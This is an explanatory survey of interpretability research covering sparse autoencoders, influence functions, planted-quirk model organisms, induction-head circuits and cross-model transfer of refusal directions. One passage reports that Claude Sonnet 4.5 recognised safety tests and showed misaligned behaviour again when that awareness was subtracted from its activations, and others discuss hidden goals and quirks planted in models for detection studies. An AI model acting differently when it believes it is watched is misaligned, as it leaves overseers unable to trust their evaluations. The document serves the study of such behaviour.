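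But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods could also find such flaws. It also tested sparse autoencoders on a wider range of probing tasks. They sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. Other groups reported disappointing results for unlearning and steering. Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority because of these combined results.

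Neel Nanda, who leads the team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. The team also found that linear probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

That division of labour still seems right in 2026. Researchers continue to use learned dictionaries to explore models, and newer methods such as ASPD build on them. Gemma Scope 2 appeared after its team had lowered their expectations. The hope that a better autoencoder would recover a model's true list of concepts has far less support than it did in 2024.

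### Would a small test have shown the problem earlier?

Early evidence from a smaller model was mixed. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) includes an experiment on GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion weights). A single dictionary entry for anger steered the model better than an existing steering vector did, but the results for a wedding steering vector were less clear. A team that had used anger to decide whether to proceed would have gone ahead with more confidence than one that had used weddings.

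Testing more concepts would have helped. If sparse autoencoders beat the baseline on 20 per cent of concepts, a test on one concept gives a misleading pass one time in five. Requiring them to win on at least five of ten concepts reduces that chance to about 3 per cent.

The choice of concepts also matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that the method did better on simple datasets where a single entry matched the concept. Small models are most likely to represent such concepts clearly, so starting with small models could have favoured the method. Harmful intent is also a poor test concept for GPT-2, which was never trained to answer or refuse requests. A broad comparison on small models would probably have lowered expectations, but it could not have shown how well the method would work on a chat model.

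Smith and colleagues could have tried the useful task earlier on the large model itself. They used 8,910 examples in total. If each had 200 tokens, running them through Gemma 2 9B would take about five minutes on one A100, and a linear probe trains in seconds. Once the autoencoder existed, the comparison needed little extra compute. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was working on reconstruction, and much more after it switched to useful tasks. Starting with a small model saves little when the large model and its explainer are already available. A team in that position gains more by comparing its method with a simple baseline before spending months improving it.

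### Open model suites and fine-tuning

Some questions can't be answered by studying a single finished model. Open suites help with some of these by providing many related models. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, includes models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the same text in the same order. Each main model comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a family of language models released with training data, code and checkpoints.

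A researcher can use checkpoints to find out when a mechanism appeared, without retraining the model. If the suite includes several sizes, the researcher can also see whether the mechanism changes as models grow, as Heap and colleagues did when they compared trained and random transformers. But a suite contains only the variations that its developers trained. The sets of nine seeds that Trott used stop at 410 million weights, and researchers can't use a suite to study the effects of a training method that none of its models used.

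Some of those cases need only fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 80 minutes on an A100 at Steerling-8B's speed, a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. They couldn't remove the cue from the data, so while fine-tuning the model they blocked the directions in its activations that represented the unwanted concept. This tested a change to training without a new pretraining run.

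Researchers can also fine-tune explainers. Smith and colleagues adapted existing autoencoders to chat data and found them about as good for probing as autoencoders trained from scratch on chat data.

Fine-tuning can't replace pretraining for every question. Traces of the earlier training stay in the weights, as they did in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. Fine-tuning experiments show how a method changes a network that already has abilities, but they are weaker evidence of what the method would do while those abilities form. This matters for gradient routing and sparse training, which are meant to control how abilities form.

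### The dispute over where to start

Large models are already available, but researchers disagree about whether to start with them. The team at Google DeepMind has given up on completely reverse engineering models and recommends working on today's capable ones. It advises giving each project a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards a goal for future models. It also advises trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only when those fail.

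The best example of this approach comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. The method did not require a sparse autoencoder, and using one did not improve the results. Earlier models had barely shown awareness of being tested, so nobody could have studied it by starting small.

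Google DeepMind doesn't rule out work on toy models or GPT-2, but it asks for a stronger justification because those models' quirks may not carry over to the models people care about.

Critics reply that this standard will discourage research aimed at understanding models. Looking inside a model takes more work than changing the prompt, and if both methods are judged by the same metric, the simpler one will usually win. Work that teaches researchers something about the model without improving the metric then looks like failure. Such work could matter for interpreting the Sonnet result. The subtracted direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility and doesn't think it happened, but researchers can't settle the question from the 8 per cent figure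 alone, without finding out what the direction represents.

Google DeepMind responds that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, one team can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another team to find it, or researchers can use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. This deals with the objection for any explanation that makes a prediction researchers can check now.

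This argument is less convincing for basic science whose use nobody can foresee. A reader of the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks the field has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy doing it. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, takes a middle position, exploring freely and using objective tasks mainly to check its findings.

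ARC wants almost the reverse order, in which researchers fully understand slightly complex models before claiming to understand large ones. Its strongest evidence is its own failure to fully understand the AlgZoo network with 432 weights, which can't be blamed on expensive training or a vaguely defined task. Proxy tasks also test only the inputs that researchers think to try. An explanation that could predict a network's accuracy without running the network on examples might reveal rare failures that no test set contains.

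Google DeepMind argues against waiting because partial understanding has already been useful, while progress towards complete understanding has been disappointing. It also gives considerable weight to the possibility that very powerful AI is only two to five years away, which leaves little time for a programme that must finish with small networks first. It can't rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed, and would judge it by its results on tasks. ARC already has an objective test, which is comparison with random sampling. Both groups therefore accept the need for a strict measure of progress, but ARC's measure doesn't require the work to be immediately useful.

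Researchers who start with large models sometimes have to return to toy models. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a language model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. To describe circuits that hold across many prompts, researchers must deal with interference weights, which are connections between features that arise from superposition and may play no useful part in the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, nearly three years after Elhage and colleagues had used toy models to study superposition.

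## How results on simple tasks mislead about larger models

A method can work well on a small network and fail on a larger one. The best-documented case is the influence function, which estimates a training example's effect using less compute than datamodels. On a small network, researchers can check the estimate by removing the example and retraining.

### Influence functions in deeper networks

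Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from statistics. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g_t the gradient of the loss on a test example t. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. With n training examples, removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

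(1/n) g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing z changes their sum by g_z/n, and the weights move until the remaining gradients cancel again. The weights move farther in directions where the loss is flatter, which is why the formula contains the inverse of H. Multiplying this movement by g_t gives the change in the test loss.

A model has a single weight, trained to be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with half the squared distance as its loss. The best weight is their average, 3. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the weight by 1, to 2. The weight actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. In this model the estimated change is always (n − 1)/n times the true change, so it is a third too small with three examples and almost exact with 55,000.

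The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Neither assumption holds for deep networks. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, and if it curves downwards, the estimated movement can point the wrong way.

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression on MNIST, where the assumptions hold. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then checked 100 images on a small convolutional network, where the assumptions fail, and concluded that the estimates were still informative.

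Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, extended the comparison to deeper networks. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training the finished network for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if both put the training images in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The "hardest" test image has the highest loss, and the "typical" one has the median loss.

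| Network, from shallow to deep | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, typical | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network in the first row has 2,600 weights and resembles the one Koh and Liang used. A researcher who tested only that network would have had good reason to trust the method, but the method already did much worse on LeNet, which has 44,000 weights. All of these networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, during training. Without it, the small network's correlation on the hardest image fell from 0.87 to 0.35.

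The method's results on MNIST, whether good or bad, would not have predicted all of its results on harder datasets. With the same network, its estimates were mostly better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Basu and colleagues attribute to the network having less spare capacity on the harder task. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the estimates from ResNet18 were poor.

The problem can be found in small networks. Basu and colleagues also trained tiny networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could calculate H exactly. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Testing several small networks of different shapes in 2017 could have exposed the weakness three years earlier.

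The strongest objection to these results is that the low correlations on ImageNet may reflect noise in the retraining check as much as errors in the estimate. With a ResNet-50 of 25.5 million weights, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But when the team continued training without removing anything, the loss on one of those images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples, which should have a larger effect. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also re-examined the procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates, and considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

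Retraining also takes too much compute for larger models. Forty partial runs, each 6 per cent of a full training run, add up to 2.4 full runs for a single test example. For Steerling-8B, that would be about 386,000 GPU-hours, before any repeats to average out the noise.

#### What the estimates measure

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers a diagnosis. In practice, researchers replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal so that it has an inverse. The resulting estimate doesn't approximate retraining. It approximates the proximal Bregman response, which is the set of weights θ that minimises

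average change in the outputs + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + ε × loss on z,

where θ₀ stands for the finished network's weights. The first term measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved from the finished network's outputs. Setting ε to −1/n corresponds to removing z. The estimate therefore describes a small adjustment to the finished network, one that makes it slightly worse on z while its other outputs and its weights stay close to what they were. A network trained from scratch without z could end up somewhere quite different.

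This reinterpretation let researchers use the method on models they could never retrain. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the modified form for language models. Barez and colleagues (2026) still say that the original form performs poorly in practice, and present the proximal Bregman response as a way to avoid the original's unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the modified estimates to weight each example when building a steering vector. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of whole groups, checks its estimates against the proximal Bregman response instead of the retraining objective.

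That check is feasible because it starts from the finished model. However, good agreement with it doesn't show whether a model would still have learned an unwanted behavior if certain documents had been left out of its training data. Koh and Liang set out to answer that kind of question, but for large models there is still no reliable way to do so with little compute.

### Simplified transformers on new data

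Influence functions became less accurate on different networks, but an explanation can also fail on the network it describes when the inputs change. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this for the common practice of compressing a network's activations into a few dimensions and interpreting what is left.

The first task used strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. A two-layer transformer had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which requires finding the opening bracket it matches. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses this depth to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. The network was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing it had seen in training, almost perfect on new patterns,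 and about 75 per cent accurate on nesting deeper than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the network's second layer, which works by comparing a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier ones. When they kept only four dimensions of these vectors, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but on unseen patterns it made many errors that the original did not. A researcher who relied on the simplified network would have wrongly concluded that the original network could not handle unseen patterns.

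The team traced part of the problem to the compression, which mainly kept coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These were enough for the easier strings, but the harder ones required finer distinctions. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The team made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the original network.

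The second task was closer to practical use. Four-layer transformers learned to predict the next character in Java functions, and the team tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Models with simplified attention heads matched the originals less often on the unfamiliar languages, but showed no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. The largest gap came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement with the original to 75 per cent on Java and as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. That head appeared to use the same two-step lookup as the small transformer that reads A B C A B and predicts C.

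Friedman and colleagues think that including unusual inputs when fitting the simplification could shrink these gaps in some cases. But compression keeps whatever varies most between inputs, so it can drop a feature that varies little but is essential on rare inputs. They also used small models and simplified one component at a time, so they don't know how large the gaps would be for whole circuits in a large language model.

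An explanation of how a language model handles one narrow kind of sentence may fail on ordinary text, because other features in superposition may become active. Toy models have an advantage here, since a researcher can examine everything a model was trained to do if it was trained only on the narrow task. The bracket experiment shows the limit of this advantage, because the explanation failed only on strings outside the training data. Testing an explanation on such strings requires no new training run, so researchers have little reason to skip it.

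### Model organisms that are too easy to read

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known odd behaviour, so that they can test methods for finding it. This gives them a known answer in a real language model, but the answer covers only the behaviour, not where or how the weights produce it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way researchers plant a behaviour in a model affects how easily other researchers can find it. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They trained 61 models with seven recipes, starting from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, two language models with about a billion weights each.

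Six of the recipes add the quirk to a finished model. They train it on example conversations, documents that describe the behaviour, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, is meant to be more realistic and adds the quirk during the preference training that the model goes through anyway. The altered pairs make up less than 2.5 per cent of the about 378,000 pairs in that training.

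A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the team adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all of them came within six percentage points of the integrated version's rate. The team also left out the submarine models trained on documents, because a reader could sometimes guess the quirk from those models' ordinary answers.

The first detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It received the difference between the altered model's activations and those of an earlier version without the quirk, both computed on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second language model read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what had changed.

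| How the model got its quirk | Average share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a trained model | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

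The distilled models come from another set of 96 students, most of which learned their quirk by imitating one of the trained models. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to rule out subliminal learning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods leave traces of their unnatural training text in the model, and that students avoid this because they train only on text in their teacher's ordinary style. Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, though. Quirks were easy to detect in students of models that had only been instructed to behave oddly, but many of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated answers.

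A different method, the logit lens, converts activations directly into the words they would promote. The next table shows the probability it gave to submarine-related words in the last layer of the OLMo models.

| Training recipe | Mentions submarines on military prompts | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Later preference training, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
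| Later preference training, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The quirk is 20 times as visible in the last row as in the first, although the model in the first row shows it slightly more often. A team that tested the logit lens only on the usual kind of model organism would have greatly overestimated how well it works. Results also varied widely for the other two methods, steering with activation differences and a variant of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. No ranking of the recipes held for every quirk, method and base model.

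Researchers usually make such tests harder by mixing in unrelated data. An earlier study by Minder and colleagues found that this reliably weakened detection, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk. Both pairs in the table above fit that finding. With the activation oracle, however, mixing lowered accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Most of the unrelated examples came from a dataset that was about 36 per cent duplicates, so they were less varied than the team had intended. These results cast doubt on mixing as a dependable way to make a test harder, but they don't overturn the earlier finding.

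Each of these models has roughly 10,000 times as many weights as the digit classifier priced earlier, so a large model alone doesn't make a test realistic. A harder test isn't necessarily more realistic either, because nobody knows whether a harmful behaviour that arose by accident would look more like an integrated quirk, a distilled one or neither. The three quirks are also benign, and the integrated recipe changes only one phase of training. The team checked for random variation by reordering the training data. This barely changed the results, but they tried it only with the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in any case.

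Model organisms remain useful for rejecting methods, because a method that can't find a quirk in the easiest model is unlikely to find a subtler one. To show that a method works, Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing it across many recipes, including distilled models, and reporting how often each model shows its quirk. This is practical for models of this size, since adding a quirk to a finished model took about half an hour on one A100 and an integrated run took about four hours on four H100s.

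### What digit data leave out

Sometimes a small task lacks the problem a method is meant to solve. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, whereas many features of text are very rare. A method for separating rare, overlapping features might therefore succeed on MNIST without having to separate any such features.

Neuroscience had the same problem. As Friedman and colleagues recount, early research on the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Later work with more natural scenes found neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, a function that no number of experiments with bars and grids could have revealed.

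The usual remedy is to build the missing property into the toy task, as Elhage and colleagues did by making their invented features rare. This works well for properties researchers already know about, but it can't help with one they first notice in a large model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests.

### Tuning until something works

Quick experiments make it easy to run enough seeds, but also to keep trying until one succeeds. Suppose a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a researcher tries it on five tasks with four settings each, and the 20 results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Those 20 attempts take minutes on digit tasks. If the researcher reports only the successful one, readers can't tell it from a real result.

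Selection can happen without bad intent. Koh and Liang checked their estimates on the training images with the largest estimated influence, which is where a user would look first. When Basu and colleagues instead chose images nearer the bottom of the ranking, on a similar small network, the estimates agreed much less with retraining. Even among the top images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Szablewski and colleagues report each model's score at whichever layer scored best, and they note that their error bars for the activation oracle don't account for that choice.

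A researcher can guard against this by tuning on some tasks and then running the final version once on a held-out task. A useless method's chance of passing that test is back to 5 per cent, no matter how much tuning came before.

Stephen Casper, who set the transformer puzzle described earlier, argues that toy problems, cherry-picked models and tasks, and a lack of scalability have helped make mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. In the same discussion, a reader defended toy problems as a way to develop immature methods. The reader argued that a new approach often performs too badly at first to justify a large budget, and that a toy problem lets researchers isolate one part of the difficulty and improve the method cheaply. More people can also afford to take part, and solutions that don't scale can be discarded later.

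The defence is sound if someone carries out that last step. With influence functions, three years passed before Basu and colleagues published their broad comparison, even though the deeper networks they used already existed in 2017. Casper's complaint is strongest where a field rewards new toy results more than attempts to find where old ones fail. It is weaker as an argument against toy problems themselves, because researchers can just as well cherry-pick results on a large model, and few others can afford to repeat the work.

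### What an author may claim from a toy result

A result on a toy task can refute a general claim more easily than it can establish one. Friedman and colleagues needed only small transformers to disprove the claim that a simplification that matches a network on familiar data will match it on all data. To show that some simplification does match on all data, they would have had to test far more than brackets and code.

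For a positive result, the author should name the network, the data and the check. Take the 0.87 that Basu and colleagues measured on their smallest network. An author might be tempted to write:

> Influence functions identify the training examples responsible for a neural network's predictions.

The measurement supports a much narrower sentence:

A convolutional network with 2,600 weights was trained on MNIST with weight decay. For the hardest test image, the estimated influence of the 40 top-ranked training images had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the effect of removing each one and briefly continuing training.

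The first sentence covers every network and every prediction. It also describes a correlation as responsibility, although the experiment measured only whether the estimates ranked 40 images in roughly the right order. From the second sentence, a reader can see exactly what to change in the next experiment, such as the depth of the network, the test image or the weight decay, and each of those changes lowered the correlation. An author who expects the result to hold in larger networks can still say so by presenting it as a prediction and naming a result that would prove it wrong.

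## Which findings have held across model sizes

Testing whether a result holds in a larger network requires first deciding what would count as the same result there. Parts can't be matched by their labels, because the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. The third head of layer 4 in one model has no natural counterpart in another, even if both models were built and trained the same way. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond. The last column of the table applies them to the lookup circuit that predicts C after A B C A B.

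| Correspondence | What the two models share | In the lookup circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Parts that do the same job | A head finds what followed the earlier B |
| Timing | When the parts appear in training | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | The layer, or the fraction of the model's depth | The head sits at a similar relative depth |
| Relation | How the parts connect to other parts | An earlier head marks each token with the one before it |
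| Place in weight space | The geometry of the weights | The head's weights have a similar structure |

Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary. Two models can do the same job in different layers, but they are more likely to do it in the same way if their timing or connections also match.

Trott tested when and where attention heads that focus on the previous token emerge in 36 Pythia models. He gave each model sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and measured how much of each head's attention went to that token. He ran all 576 checkpoints on a laptop.

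The heads appeared at about the same time in all four sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and developed along similar curves. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. The curves of larger models started slightly earlier and rose more steeply, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token. The layer where the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

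The correlations overstate how closely the timing agrees, because any two curves that start low and climb once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, so only four cover the rest of each curve. More fundamentally, Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so his test does not establish whether they share a function. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) warns against inferring a head's role from its attention pattern.

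### Induction heads

Researchers call the second head in the lookup circuit an induction head. They first found it in two-layer transformers that had attention but no neuron blocks. One-layer transformers didn't have it, because the circuit needs a head in an earlier layer to mark the tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

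"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that in every model studied with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply during the same short period early in training. The paper tests the connection by changing the attention mechanism so that each position also carries information about the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads. With this change, a one-layer model showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

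The team had no complete removal experiments for its larger models and rated its evidence for them as medium and correlational. It argued that many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation was a shared mechanism. But a measurement can stay the same while the mechanism changes. For example, the in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. The large models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover.

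Later work supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models artificial token sequences to learn from the prompt, then removed all the induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

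It is less clear that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. The two kinds are separate but correlated mechanisms in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

The evidence about location in weight space comes from toy models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. Three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, which have a different architecture and are trained on a much more varied task.

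### The same steps with different parts

A circuit for a whole task is harder to compare across models because more parts have to match. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One is the name task studied earlier in GPT-2 small, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each model and checkpoint, the team searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

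In the fully trained model with 160 million weights, the circuit for this task has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that John has already appeared.
2. Another group of heads uses this to turn attention away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy her name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues measured each step's share of the effect in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The heads in the last step accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect at their point in the circuit, and the other steps generally accounted for more than half. These shares stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed. The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

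Individual heads were less stable. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to copy names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task. Circuit size also tended to grow with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. A researcher who knows the small model's circuit therefore knows which kinds of head to look for in a larger one, but not where they are or how many there will be.

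The same kind of attention head can also have opposite effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the correct name, but help in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name.

The Pythia models share a design and training text, and the team chose tasks that small models could do. The team warned that harder tasks might allow more solutions and show different trends. Work on other models supports this caution. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with the Qwen2.5 models and found that the design of the attention layers had more effect than the number of weights on how concentrated a circuit was. Within Qwen2.5, the circuits for recalling facts abruptly collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain model size.

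Even one model can use different mechanisms for different versions of the same task. In all three models that *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined, some versions of the name task had circuits that failed on each other's prompts. A comparison across sizes must therefore use the same version for every model, or a difference between versions could look like a difference between models. The choice of prompts and scoring may also affect whether a small model seems able to do the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57 per cent of the time.

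### A task that only the large model could do

Some mechanisms can't be studied in small models because those models can't do the task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-weight language model, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion weights did no better than guessing among four options. The smaller models also failed on artificial questions that required no knowledge. The team suspected that the task isn't hard for a neural network, but that multiple-choice questions were too rare in the training text for the smaller models to learn the format.

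Methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a neuron block, for a total of 5,200 parts. Researchers calculated each part's direct effect on the scores of the four answer letters and picked out 45 parts that accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When they inserted the activations of those 45 parts from a run on one question into a run on another, the model gave the first question's answer most of the time.

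The team had less success explaining what the parts compute. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. On ordinary questions, a three-dimensional compression of the signals that determine where these heads attend did not harm performance. The team proposed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as second or third. That cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the labels made a difference. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did badly.

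The techniques for finding parts of the model therefore scaled better than the explanation of what those parts do. Circuit studies of models this large are still rare. Most circuit studies use models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026).

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Researchers can also test whether two models correspond by moving a finding from one into the other. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) with 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model can be the source or the target, giving 110 ordered pairs.

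One of the findings they transferred from one model to another was the refusal direction, which makes a chat model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. The team computed it in the source model by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. Finally, they passed the direction through the map, added the result to the target's activations and compared the effect with that of adding the target's own refusal direction.

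The team also transferred a direction that picks out correct answers and a probe that tells positive reviews from negative ones. The refusal and correct-answer rows give the transferred direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. The last row gives the transferred probe's accuracy, compared with 89.5 per cent for the target model's own probe.

| Carried finding | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With relevant prompts added | Map fitted on maths problems only |
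|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% | 2% |
| Correct answers, science questions | 16% | 88% | −66% |
| Correct answers, common misconceptions | 77% | 98% | 15% |
| Positive or negative reviews | 81.7% | 89.6% | 57.5% |

Random directions reproduced at most 1 per cent of the refusal effect. Success depended on whether the prompts used to fit the map covered the part of the activations that the finding relies on. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough.

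Coverage matters because the map can learn how the models correspond only along directions in which its data vary. Fitting shrinks each direction by the factor

v/(v + λ),

where v is the total squared variation of the data along that direction and λ is a constant that discourages large entries in the map. Suppose two models match exactly and have just two directions, with v = 100 for one and v = 1 for the other, and λ = 10. The map keeps 91 per cent of the first direction and 9 per cent of the second. A finding that uses both equally, written (1, 1), arrives as (0.91, 0.09), which points about 39 degrees away from where it should. Prompts that vary more along the second direction would correct this.

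Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score is the length of the shrunken direction divided by its original length, which is 0.65 here. In the refusal experiments, runs with a score of at least 0.95 reproduced an average of 99 per cent of the effect, while runs with a score below 0.8 reproduced only 4 per cent.

Model size mattered little once the map was fitted on relevant prompts. A refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights reproduced 101 per cent of the effect in a Llama model with 70 billion. Transfer to the two smallest target models also worked well, although a 2026 study by Agarwal had found that transfer got worse below about 1.7 billion weights. The refusal direction worked halfway through the layers of most models, but in the largest Qwen model it worked only at a point three-quarters of the way through.

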